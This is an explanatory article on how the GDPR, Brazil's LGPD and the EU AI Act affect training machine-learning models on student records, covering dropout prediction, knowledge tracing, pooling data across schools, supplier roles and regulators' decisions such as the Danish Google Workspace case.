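# How data protection law shapes machine learning on student records

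## What are student records used for in machine learning?

Schools and universities keep records on their students, including enrolment forms, grades, attendance, financial aid and test results. Where teaching happens on a screen, they also keep a log of every exercise a student attempts. Machine learning builds a program, called a model, by fitting it to past examples instead of writing out its rules, and researchers and companies use student records as the examples. Most of this work involves predicting who will drop out or get low grades, predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly, or choosing what the student should practise next. Because the records describe real people, many of them children, data protection law governs what anyone may do with them.

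### Dropout, the next answer and the next exercise

Dropout prediction is usually a yes-or-no question. A developer fits a model to past students' early records and eventual outcomes, and the model can then estimate the risk for new students. In *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction*, Fields, Islam and colleagues (2026) used 48 variables per student from Concordia University Wisconsin, including admission test scores, credits attempted and earned, each term's grade average, financial aid and participation in support programmes. School data can go back much further. In *Machine Learning Predicts Upper Secondary Education Dropout*, Psyridou, Prezja and colleagues (2024) followed children in Finland for 13 years, from kindergarten to Grade 9, and used measures of cognitive skill, motivation, behaviour and well-being.

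Grade prediction uses much the same material. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Data-Driven Education* (Khalil, Shakya and Liu, 2025) uses two datasets, one of which contains the marks of 395 secondary-school mathematics students and their questionnaire answers about their families and social lives. *Centralized vs. Federated Learning for Educational Data Mining* (Tertulino, 2025) uses eleven facts about Brazilian ninth-graders, such as family income, race and their parents' education, to predict whether they scored above the median in mathematics.

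Schools use such predictions in early warning systems, which flag students for extra help. These systems do not always need machine learning. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out that an early warning system can be a rule that sends a warning whenever a grade average falls below a set level, which needs no training data. The reason to use a trained model is that it may pick up patterns that school leaders have not noticed.

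The second task, knowledge tracing, works on a finer scale. The record is a sequence of exercises, and in the standard formulation, which *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) sets out, each exercise $e_i$ has three parts: the question $q_i$, its teaching features $c_i$ (mainly the skill it exercises) and the result $r_i$, correct or incorrect. Given everything up to exercise $t$, the model estimates the probability that the student will get the next one right:

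$$\hat{r}_{t+1} = F_{\theta}(q_{t+1}, c_{t+1}, \{e_i\}_{i=1}^{t})$$

Real logs contain much more than three items. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset for testing whether large language models can do knowledge tracing, includes the text of each question, the student's actual answer, the number of hints used, whether the student revealed the solution before responding, and the time. A few months of these records show in detail how a child works and where they get stuck.

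Recommender systems use the same logs to choose exercises for students. *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (Tertulino and Almeida, 2025, substantially revised in November 2026) uses 234,294 answers by 1,159 students on 121 skills from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform. Its model estimates whether a student will get at least 70 per cent of the questions on a skill right in a later stretch of work. The recommender then ranks the skills for that student and picks from the ranking. The main inputs are the student's past success rate, the number of questions the student has attempted, and how often students in general succeed on the skill.

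### Training a model and checking it

Logistic regression is about the simplest model that anyone uses for dropout. It multiplies each item in a student's record by a number, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)$$

The $x$'s are the items, such as days absent or the last mathematics grade, and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. The numbers $b$ and $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are the model's parameters ($\theta$ in the knowledge-tracing formula also stands for parameters). Training means finding good values for them. The computer starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's predictions with what happened to past students, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Neural networks train in the same way but have more parameters; the small one in Tertulino's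 experiment has about 5,600. Training produces a list of numbers, so a developer can send a model elsewhere without sending the student files, though someone may still be able to learn about the students from those numbers.

A model can score well on the records it was trained on by fitting patterns that occur in them only by chance. Developers therefore hold back some records as test data and evaluate the model only on those. Khalil and colleagues, for example, trained on 80 per cent of the records and tested on the other 20 per cent.

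The most obvious measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, but it is easy to misread. Of the 720 students in Fields and colleagues' data, 528 stayed and 192 left. A model that predicts that everybody stays is right 73.3 per cent of the time but identifies nobody who needs help. Any reported accuracy has to be compared with this figure, called the majority-class baseline. Three researchers built models on the Concordia records, and accuracy calculated from their published figures is about 80 per cent, six to eight points above the baseline. Those models correctly identified between 37 and 42 per cent of the students who left.

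The baseline accuracy a model must beat differs from task to task. Tertulino split the pupils at the median of their Brazilian mathematics scores, so predicting the same outcome for every pupil gives 50 per cent. In Tertulino and Almeida's tutoring test data, 64.3 per cent of the cases are successes, so always predicting success gives that accuracy. An accuracy of 64 per cent would therefore be a meaningful improvement on the baseline for the mathematics scores but no improvement for the tutoring data.

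For this reason many papers report AUC (area under the curve) instead, or as well. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Psyridou and colleagues reached 0.61 with data up to Grade 6, which means that, given one pupil who later dropped out of upper secondary school and one who did not, the model rated the first as the greater risk about 61 times in 100. With data up to Grade 9, the AUC rose to 0.65. University models do better because they use more recent records and predict less far ahead. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023) reports AUCs between 0.7 and 0.9 for the best models of first-year dropout.

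AUC does not depend on how common dropout is or on where the developer sets the cutoff for "at risk", but it can still mislead. When Tertulino and Almeida computed their input features in a way that leaked information about the answers, a model's AUC was 0.928 on the data used for tuning but only 0.719 on the test data. They also calculate AUC within each student, because an ordinary AUC mostly compares different students, while a recommender only has to rank one student's skills correctly.

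### Why developers want records from many schools

Suppose a state education department wants a software company to build one dropout model for fifty municipal schools, each with 400 pupils, and one pupil in twenty leaves during the year. Each school then has about 20 leavers. If the company holds back a fifth of the records for testing, each school provides 16 leavers to learn from and 4 to test on, and 4 cases are too few to tell a good model from a lucky one. Accuracy would be a nearly useless measure, because a model that predicted nobody would leave would be right 95 per cent of the time. A school could add earlier years, but ten years of files would still yield only 200 leavers, some of them from a time when the school was quite different. The fifty schools together have 20,000 pupils and 1,000 leavers in a single year.

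*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* uses the term "cold start" for the problem a small school faces when its district has too little historical data to train an accurate model and has to borrow from other districts. Education authorities have built large collections of data for such uses. *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) describes a system in the US state of Wisconsin that predicts how likely over 225,000 students in grades six to nine are to graduate. It also describes work by Lee and Chung on 165,715 high-school students from South Korea's national education information system.

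A small school that uses a finished model from elsewhere will often get poor predictions. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) tested models on courses that were not in their training data. At another university, where the share of at-risk students was very different, the predictions were generally close to random. This was partly because a threshold that suits a course where few students struggle can put nearly every student in the same category in a course where many do. A better threshold would help with that problem, but the study also found limits to how well models transfer between institutions.

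This finding supports gathering training records from every school that will use the model. It also counts somewhat against using one model for all of them. If schools differ enough that a model trained at one fails at another, a shared model may also suit some schools poorly, and the fifty schools would have to check results school by school.

Recommenders have another reason to combine data. One input in Tertulino and Almeida's model is the general success rate on a skill, which cannot be computed from a single student's log.

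### The two laws and the roles they create

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Brazil passed its *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (LGPD), Law 13,709, in August 2018. The law took effect on 18 September 2020, and according to DataGuidance, a legal information service, its enforcement provisions followed on 1 August 2021. The LGPD binds public bodies as well as companies, and its general rules expressly apply to the states and municipalities that run most Brazilian public schools.

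Both laws apply to personal data, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, for instance through an identification number or a combination of physical, economic or social characteristics. The definition in Article 5 of the LGPD is shorter but has the same meaning. The European Commission, in a draft *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025) on whether Brazil protects data well enough to receive it freely from Europe, found that the Brazilian definition corresponds to the European one. So a row in the dropout file or a log of exercises is personal data even if it has an enrolment number instead of a name, as long as someone can reasonably trace the number to the pupil.

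The European definition of personal data has been under negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (22 October 2026) that the Council, which represents the member states, wants to keep the existing definition. Talks between the EU institutions were still to come.

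The laws regulate "processing", which covers practically anything done with personal data. Brazil's definition includes collection, use, storage, transfer and deletion. Copying the fifty schools' files to one server is processing, and so is training a model on them, wherever the computer is.

Responsibility depends on who makes the decisions. A controller is the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. In the example, each school, or the municipality that runs it, starts out as the controller of its own pupils' records. The state department does not run these schools, but it also becomes a controller if it decides that there will be a shared dropout model and what the model is for. The software company is a processor while it follows instructions, but not if it starts using the records for its own purposes, such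 as improving a product it sells elsewhere.

### The claim

Papers on methods that train models without moving student records often begin by discussing the law. Tertulino puts the legal case strongly, arguing that privacy legislation such as the LGPD "restricts the centralization of sensitive student data" and so makes it "legally and ethically unfeasible" to gather raw data from several institutions on one server. Tertulino's remedy is federated learning, in which a server sends the model to each school, the school trains it on its own records, and only the changed parameters are sent back. Tertulino calls these parameters anonymous and the resulting model fully compliant with privacy law, and adds that "the alternative to a privacy-preserving collaborative model is often no model at all".

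Others put it more cautiously. Fields and colleagues write that the GDPR and FERPA, the US law on educational records, create significant obstacles to collaboration, but they also name institutions' own policies, which a university can change without a change in the law. Tertulino and Almeida, in the 2026 revision, no longer describe central training as unfeasible. They write that the LGPD and the GDPR limit processing to what its purpose requires, under the principle of data minimisation, and they present federated learning as a technical means of applying that principle. This is a much weaker claim, because whether a rule against using more data than necessary also prevents putting data in one place depends on what the purpose requires.

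Tertulino's version combines several claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that the GDPR and the LGPD stop the fifty schools from pooling their records, or make it so hard that nobody would try. The texts of the two laws and the decisions of regulators can settle that. Federated learning keeps the files at the schools, but this does not prove that the parameters sent back are anonymous, that the shared model predicts as well as a central one, or that the arrangement meets the other legal duties. Experiments can test for leakage and accuracy, but compliance also needs legal analysis.

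The last claim, which papers mostly leave implicit, is that developers adopt these methods because of the law. Citing the LGPD in a paper's introduction is weak evidence for this, since a researcher who already works on federated learning has a reason to cite a law that makes the work look necessary. Better evidence would be a company or education authority that trained models centrally, changed its method, and gave the law as its reason. The evidence would also have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as schools refusing to hand over their files whatever the law permits.

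## Do the GDPR and the LGPD forbid pooling student records?

Neither the GDPR nor the LGPD has an article that forbids gathering records from several schools in one place. The GDPR's definition of a filing system, in Article 4(6), includes sets of data "whether centralised, decentralised or dispersed". Article 5 of the LGPD, in the consolidated text of the Câmara dos Deputados, defines a database as a structured set of personal data in one place or several. Some provisions favour moving data. Under Article 1(3) of the GDPR, data protection cannot be a reason to restrict the flow of personal data within the EU. Article 25 of the LGPD requires public data to be in an interoperable format, so that public bodies can share them to carry out policies and provide services.

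The highest courts of the EU and Brazil have accepted central databases under certain conditions. In *Huber v Germany* (2008), an Austrian living in Germany objected to a central register of foreign nationals. The EU Court of Justice, applying the directive that preceded the GDPR, held that such a register could be necessary if it contained only the data authorities needed to apply residence law and if centralising the data helped them apply that law more effectively. It also held that keeping records on named individuals for statistics was not necessary. In September 2022, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled on a federal decree that covered data sharing between agencies and a central register of citizens. It allowed the sharing if the purpose is legitimate and specific, the use is compatible with that purpose, and the agencies share only the minimum they need.

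The laws attach quite a few conditions to pooling. Some depend on who pools the records and why, so the same fifty schools can face different obstacles in two projects.

### A legal basis for the pool

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, meaning one of the grounds the law lists. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six and Article 7 of the LGPD lists ten. Consent comes first in both lists but has no priority over the other grounds.

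Writers on education often overlook the alternatives to consent. *Mining for Knowledge, Not Trouble*, a review by Ismayilzada, Karimov and Saarela of how the GDPR affects research on student data, treats consent as the normal requirement, then notes that it is hard to collect at scale and that students who withdraw it leave gaps in the dataset. Projects that rely on consent do face these problems, and the LGPD adds to them. A controller who obtained data by consent needs a separate, specific consent to share them with another controller (Article 7, paragraph 5), and a general authorisation is void (Article 8). For fifty schools, that could mean 20,000 forms. Consent is also doubtful in principle when a public school asks for it, because people may not be free to refuse a public authority (GDPR, recital 43). Anyone who assumes that pooling needs consent will therefore conclude that it is close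 to impossible.

Public bodies usually have better legal bases. Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR lets them process data for a task in the public interest if EU or national law gives them that task. Article 7(III) of the LGPD lets the public administration use and share data that it needs to carry out public policies, and Article 7(IV) covers studies by research bodies. European public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when they perform their tasks, so that basis matters mainly to companies.

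Families can still object when a controller does not need their consent. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a pupil or parent can object to processing for a public task, and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The Brazilian right is weaker, because when consent was not needed, Article 18 of the LGPD allows an objection only if the controller has broken the law.

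### Old records, new purpose

A school records absences to identify and follow up on missing students. Training a dropout model on those records is a further use. Under purpose limitation, a controller may not use data for a purpose incompatible with its original purpose for collecting them (GDPR Article 5(1)(b), LGPD Article 6(I)).

Article 6(4) of the GDPR allows a controller to reuse data without additional consent if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, although Ismayilzada and colleagues describe the regulation as barring any new use without such consent. To judge compatibility, the controller considers the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Predicting which students may leave, to offer them help, is close to the reason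 for keeping an attendance register. The case for compatibility is weaker if the department also wants to rank schools with the predictions, and passing the scores to employers would be very hard to defend.

The GDPR makes it easier to reuse student records for research. Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if researchers meet the conditions of Article 89. They must have safeguards that keep the data to a minimum, which may include pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes that someone can still link back to the pupils). If they can do the work with data that no longer identify anyone, they must. Article 89 also lets national law limit some rights, such as those to access and correct personal data, where they would seriously impair the research.

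The LGPD's purpose principle has no such presumption for research. Brazilian researchers depend on separate provisions for research bodies and academic work. Under all of these rules, whoever receives the records still needs a legal basis.

### How much data, and for how long

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires data minimisation, which Article 6(III) of the LGPD calls the principle of necessity. For a dropout model, it applies first to the contents of each record. The developer doesn't need pupils' home addresses or their parents' telephone numbers, and usually doesn't need names. A developer who asks for 48 variables should be able to explain why each might help.

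The law limits the number of pupils in a dataset to what the purpose requires. Ismayilzada and colleagues state that strict minimisation makes models less accurate, as if the law set a fixed maximum. One school has too few pupils who drop out to train a dropout model, which is an argument that records from many schools are necessary.

Whether the records have to be in one place is a harder question, and here the case for federated learning has some legal force. If the fifty schools could train an equally good model without copying their files to the department, the department would struggle to explain why it needs the copies. Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, supports this argument because it requires controllers to build minimisation into their systems, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. But the *Huber* judgment allows a central register that makes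 the authorities' work more effective, and a department that holds the records can find coding errors, compare schools and check whether the model works badly for some groups of pupils. The answer therefore depends on how much accuracy and control the department would lose by leaving the files at the schools, which differs between projects and cannot be determined from the statute alone.

Both laws also limit how long records can be kept. Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, controllers may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, or longer if they keep it solely for research under Article 89 safeguards. Articles 15 and 16 of the LGPD require deletion when the purpose is complete, with an exception for studies by research bodies, which must anonymise the data where possible. Pooling makes compliance more laborious because it creates a second copy of the records.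 If a school corrects a pupil's attendance record after a complaint, Article 18 of the LGPD obliges it to tell everyone it has shared the record with, so that they make the same correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 19 of the GDPR has a similar rule. The department therefore needs a way to find one child's records in the pool even after it has replaced the names with codes.

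### Race, health and religion

Both laws set stricter conditions for sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories. Their lists are similar and include race, ethnic origin, religion, health, political opinions and sex life, but not marks, attendance or family income. Tertulino's model used race. A student's disability, or a diagnosis that led to special support, counts as health data.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of these data, with some exceptions. A school system would rely mainly on those for explicit consent, substantial public interest (Article 9(2)(g)) or research (Article 9(2)(j)). The public-interest and research exceptions both need a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards for the people concerned. A university in one member state may therefore have a broader research exception than its partner in another.

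Article 11 of the LGPD has a shorter list of legal bases for sensitive data, and without consent the use must be "indispensable" to one of the listed ends. For ordinary data, the public policy basis in Article 7(III) covers policies set out in laws and regulations or backed by contracts, agreements and similar instruments, but the equivalent for sensitive data, Article 11(II)(b), covers only policies set out in laws or regulations. Article 11 also applies to data that indirectly reveal something sensitive, such as a column showing which pupils receive a particular disability benefit, if the use could harm the person.

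### Children

Article 8 of the GDPR, the best-known provision on children, has little to do with pooling. It covers only online services that are offered directly to a child and rely on consent. A child below 16 then needs a parent's authorisation, though member states may lower the age to 13. Article 8 would apply to a homework app that signs up pupils with their own consent, but not to an education department that collects attendance files under a public task. Children's interests still affect the department's compatibility test, safeguards and risk assessment.

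Article 14 of the LGPD is broader and caused more trouble. It requires any use of children's and adolescents' data to be in their best interest, and its first paragraph requires the specific consent of a parent or guardian for children. Brazilian law defines children as under 12 and adolescents as 12 to 18. Read literally, the paragraph made parental consent practically the only legal basis for using primary pupils' data, except to contact the parents or protect the child. On that reading, a state would have needed consent for each pupil before pooling its primary schools' records.

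Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, rejected that reading in May 2023. Its *Enunciado CD/ANPD nº 1*, a short statement of how it interprets the law, accepts any legal basis in Articles 7 and 11 for processing the data of children and adolescents, provided that their best interest prevails in each case. This removed what was probably the strongest textual argument that the LGPD prevents pooling. The best-interest test can still rule out some uses. A model that finds pupils who need a tutor can pass, but the same model would probably fail if schools used its scores to identify pupils likely to leave and persuade them to enrol elsewhere.

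Regulators have since tried to agree on common principles. Their international body, the Global Privacy Assembly, has over 140 member authorities from more than 90 countries, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on personal data in AI training. PrivCom, Bermuda's privacy regulator and a co-sponsor, describes the resolution as a call for lawful, fair, transparent, explainable and accountable handling of that data.

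A resolution on AI in education followed in November 2026. CNIL, the French data protection authority, chairs the working group on the subject, and its summary, *AI and Education*, lists eleven principles. The child's best interests come first. Others cover a legal basis with strict purpose limitation, impact assessments, privacy by design, limits on retention, and contracts with suppliers. None of the eleven headings is about where training data should be stored. The resolution does not bind schools, and most of its principles restate duties already in the GDPR. The regulators also committed to pressing for a legal framework for AI in education, which suggests that they find the general laws not specific enough for schools.

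### Impact assessments and servers abroad

The GDPR requires a controller to write an impact assessment before starting a project that is likely to create a high risk for people (Article 35). The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and what the controller will do about them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead (Article 36). Under guidelines that the EU's regulators adopted in 2017, a project that meets two of nine criteria usually needs an assessment. A pooled dropout model meets at least four because it scores people, works on a large scale, concerns children (whom the guidelines count as vulnerable), and combines datasets from different controllers.

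Brazil leaves more to its regulator, the ANPD. The ANPD may order a controller to produce an impact report under Article 38 of the LGPD and ask public bodies to publish theirs under Article 32.

This paperwork takes staff time that a small municipality may not have. Ismayilzada and colleagues report that the costs fall hardest on smaller institutions and that fear of breaking the rules deters many of them from using student data at all. Their evidence is a literature review with selected examples, so it cannot show how common this is. The claim is plausible, though, and would explain why people who work in schools say the law forbids something it permits.

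If the pooled records are sent abroad, further rules apply. Chapter V of the GDPR (Articles 44 to 50) restricts transfers out of the European Economic Area. The usual routes are standard contractual clauses or a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, such as the one the Commission drafted for Brazil in 2025. Article 33 of the LGPD also allows transfers to adequate countries and transfers under contractual clauses, as well as those made with specific consent, those the ANPD authorises, and those a public policy requires, if the public body announces them. It does not list research as a ground for transfer. These rules can determine which cloud service a department uses, but they do not stop fifty schools in one state from sending their files to a server in the state capital.

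### Fifty schools in a public programme

Now suppose the fifty schools are in Brazil. The state department wants each pupil's attendance, marks and background for a programme to reduce dropout, and wants a software company to train the model.

For ordinary data, Article 7(III) is a sufficient legal basis. The programme may rest on a law, a regulation, or an agreement between the state and the municipalities. Article 26 requires the sharing to serve specific public policies within the bodies' legal powers. Article 23 requires the department to publish what it is doing and on what legal authority, and to appoint a data protection officer. Meeting these requirements is routine work for the department's lawyers.

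The agreement is not enough to cover the race column. Article 11(II)(b) requires the policy to be in a law or regulation, so the department needs something like a state decree that provides for the programme. It must also show that race is indispensable to the programme, which is hard to do when race may add little to a prediction from marks and absences. Dropping the column solves the legal problem, but the department can then no longer check whether the model misses more leavers among black pupils than among white ones.

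The company's involvement is the other difficulty, because Article 26 of the LGPD prohibits public bodies from transferring personal data in their databases to private entities. Taken alone, this would be the closest either law comes to the ban that some papers describe, but the article has exceptions. They cover carrying out a public activity in decentralised form, publicly accessible data, preventing fraud or protecting the people concerned, and transfers that have a basis in law or the backing of "contracts, agreements or similar instruments". A software contract falls within the last of these. The department must notify the ANPD of the contract, and the company must follow the department's instructions (Article 39). Because governments almost always deal with suppliers under contract, this exception removes much of the prohibition's effect. A cautious department could avoid the question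 by having the company's engineers work on the department's own servers.

If the fifty schools were in an EU member state, the department would face no equivalent of Article 26 of the LGPD and would just need a processor contract with the company under Article 28 of the GDPR. Its main problem would be the earlier step of establishing that its public task has a basis in law. A statute that lets the department collect enrolment totals for planning does not obviously let it collect each child's absences to calculate a risk score. If the statute is too narrow, the parliament has to amend it. Article 9(2)(g) again requires a law for the race and health columns, and the department must complete the impact assessment before any records are transferred.

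### Fifty schools in a research project

Suppose a university wants the same records to find out which early signs predict dropout. It will publish its results and not flag individual pupils.

In Brazil, the answer depends first on the type of university. Article 5(XVIII) of the LGPD defines a research body as a public body or private non-profit organisation, established under Brazilian law and based in Brazil, with research as part of its mission. Federal universities qualify, but for-profit universities, foreign universities and the software company do not, so a consortium that includes any of them needs another legal basis for that partner. A qualifying university can use the records under Article 7(IV) and must anonymise them where possible.

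The university can use data on race more easily than the department could. Article 11(II)(c) lets research bodies use such data when it is indispensable to a study, without requiring a law or regulation that sets out a policy. Article 4 exempts uses with exclusively academic purposes from the whole law except Articles 7 and 11. Read literally, this exempts them even from the principles in Article 6 and the best-interest rule for children. The municipalities that hand over the records are not exempt, because their own purposes are not exclusively academic. They can, and probably should, insist on coded records, a deletion date and a ban on passing the data on. If the university is private, the transfer must also meet one of the exceptions in Article 26, which an agreement between the two sides would normally do.

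The LGPD's rule for public health research suggests what Brazilian legislators considered a safe way to pool personal data. Article 13 lets research bodies access databases of personal data for such studies if they process the data only within the institution, in a controlled and secure environment, and never transfer them to a third party. The article does not apply to education, but a university could copy its conditions into an agreement with the schools.

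In February 2022 Inep, the Brazilian federal institute that runs the education censuses and the national secondary-school exam, announced that it was cutting the detail in its public files on individual students, citing the LGPD. Thirty-three organisations protested that this would do enormous damage to research. The federal comptroller's office, the Controladoria-Geral da União, disagreed with a strict reading of the law in its *Nota Técnica nº 1136/2022/CGAT/DTC/STPC* (2022). It argued that the LGPD and the access-to-information law are compatible, and that the presence of personal data in a file does not by itself justify withholding it. Publication can rest on a legal obligation or a public policy under Articles 7 and 11 of the LGPD. The access law also waives consent for statistics and for scientific research of evident public interest that a law provides for, as long as the people in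 the data are not identified.

The comptroller monitors government openness, so it predictably favors disclosure, and the ANPD enforces the LGPD. But the dispute was about releasing files publicly. A closed pool at one university exposes pupils much less, so someone who finds Inep's caution reasonable can still accept such a pool.

In Europe, the GDPR's research presumption largely settles the question of purpose, so the schools need not argue that studying dropout is compatible with keeping attendance registers. A public university can usually rely on its public task as the legal basis, and a private one on legitimate interest. Article 89 then has the most practical effect. Under it, the schools should replace names with codes before sending anything and keep the key themselves, and the university has to explain why it needs records of individual pupils. Training a model is a good reason,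 because averages do not show which combinations of absences and marks came before a pupil dropped out. To use the race and health columns, the university needs a national law under Article 9(2)(j).

These advantages apply only to research. If the department wants to run the university's model on current pupils, it is no longer doing research. It needs its own legal basis to score those children and must meet the conditions for a public programme.

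### The EU AI Act asks for broader data

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, also pushes European developers to use more data from more places. It sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and point 3 of its Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on admission or assigning students to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes (including when the result steers what a student does next), assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour in tests.

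A system that chooses exercises by estimating what a pupil has learned fits the description of evaluating outcomes to steer learning. Dropout prediction is less clear, since the list does not name it. A department that uses the dropout score only to offer tutoring can argue that it does none of the four things listed. If it uses the score to direct pupils to a vocational track, it is assessing their level of education and the system is high-risk.

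Article 10 of the Act requires the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on, and take account of the place and setting where it will be used. A supplier who trains a system on data from ten city schools and sells it to fifty schools, half of them rural, would have trouble meeting this requirement. The requirement makes technical sense because models can perform badly at institutions that were not in their training data.

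Article 2(7) of the EU's AI Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reprints in its 2026 form, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions, so the Act gives no general licence to collect data. One provision covers experimental projects under a regulator's supervision, and the other, the new Article 4a, lets developers exceptionally use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added Article 4a and extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, where strictly necessary. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for tight limits in January 2026, the National Law Review reported. Article 4a keeps the conditions of the rule it replaced, including a ban on other parties receiving or accessing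 the sensitive data. A developer can therefore use Article 4a to test a model for racial bias, but not to build a pool of race data that several organisations share.

The Act also does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Article 10 therefore does not apply to the university in the example. But a department that has a high-risk system built and puts it into service under its own name is a provider under the Act and must comply with Article 10.

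The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare, according to its recitals. The new date for the uses in Annex III, including education, is 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by that update, and it covers quality management, so developers still have no official benchmark for what "sufficiently representative" means. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act as too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That seems right for the data duties, because the postponement gives developers sixteen more months but leaves the requirement for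 representative data in place.

However, representative data need not be in one place. The Act defines training data as the data used to fit a model's parameters, wherever those data are held. A developer could in principle satisfy Article 10 with records that never leave the fifty schools, but it would then have to find errors and gaps in files it cannot open.

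## May a company train on the records it holds for schools?

A company that runs software for schools may already hold the kind of records collection an education department would have to assemble. If fifty schools use the same tutoring platform, their pupils' logs are on the supplier's servers, and the supplier could train a model on them without transferring any data. Whether it may do so depends mainly on whose purpose the training serves. The company may train a model for the schools if they instruct it to. To train its own product, it needs its own legal basis, and the schools need one for sharing the data with it.

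### How a supplier becomes a controller

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, and must delete or return the data when the service ends. If it decides for itself why and how to use the data, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that use, with all of a controller's duties. Similarly, under Article 42 of the LGPD, a processor that ignores the controller's lawful instructions is liable for the resulting damage as a controller would be.

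Suppose the company that trains the dropout model for the fifty schools also sells dropout software in other states. It is a processor while it trains, tests and repairs the department's model. It becomes a controller if it adds the same records to the training data for the product it sells elsewhere, even if no employee ever opens a pupil's file. A contract clause that "instructs" the company to improve its products does not necessarily change this, because the roles depend on who actually makes the decisions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators sit, calls for a case-by-case analysis of these roles when several organisations help build an AI training set (*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, 2026).

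It is sometimes unclear whether a company's work serves a school's purpose. A tutoring platform might use answers from every school to recalibrate the difficulty of its exercises for all of them, and a school could reasonably order that as part of the service. It is much harder to see how building a new product that the school will never use serves the school's purpose.

Under guidance issued in January 2022 by CNIL, the French regulator, a controller such as a school may give a processor written permission to reuse data only after checking that the specific new purpose is compatible with the original one. A blanket permission in a supplier's standard terms is therefore not enough. CNIL thought improving a cloud service could pass this check with suitable safeguards, but marketing was unlikely to.

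The company must then find its own legal basis. It cannot automatically rely on its customers' public task, and consent raises the same problems as in any school project, so the company will usually turn to legitimate interest. The EDPB's guidelines on web scraping set out three conditions for this basis: the interest is legitimate, the company needs the personal data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. These conditions come from Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, so they apply equally to school records.

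Improving a product is a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the company has to explain why anonymous or artificial records would not work. The balancing test is harder still, because Article 6(1)(f) gives particular weight to children, and pupils did not choose the supplier and cannot easily refuse to use it. A company might pass if it wants coded exercise results to tune a small knowledge-tracing model, but probably not if it wants essays and behaviour notes for a general chatbot. Legitimate interest is not a basis for using sensitive data under either law, so the company would have to leave out the health and race columns in any case.

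Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, has already restricted AI training that relied on legitimate interest. In July 2024 it ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, partly because of the risk to children and the obstacles Meta had created to objecting. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and leave out the accounts of under-18s until the ANPD reached a final decision. A school supplier would have a weaker case than a social media company, because pupils cannot close their school accounts. A public school in Brazil would also have to reconcile sharing the records with Article 26 of the LGPD, which ties public bodies' data sharing to specific public policies that may not include a supplier's product development.

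### Denmark and Austria

The Danish case began with a parent's complaint in Helsingør, a municipality whose schools used Google's Chromebooks and Workspace for Education software. In July 2022 the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, banned Helsingør from using Workspace. It suspended the ban that September while the municipality worked to comply. The authority then examined how Google used pupils' data for its own purposes, and issued a decision covering 53 municipalities on 30 January 2024.

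Datatilsynet considered that the municipalities were disclosing data to Google when Google used it for its own purposes, and asked whether Danish school law authorised the disclosure. It accepted disclosure so that Google could provide the services, make them more secure and reliable, communicate with the municipalities and meet legal obligations. It found that the law did not authorise disclosure for maintaining and improving Workspace, ChromeOS and the Chrome browser, measuring their performance, or developing new features. In its view, the municipalities' legal duty to teach children did not allow them to supply data for a company's product development.

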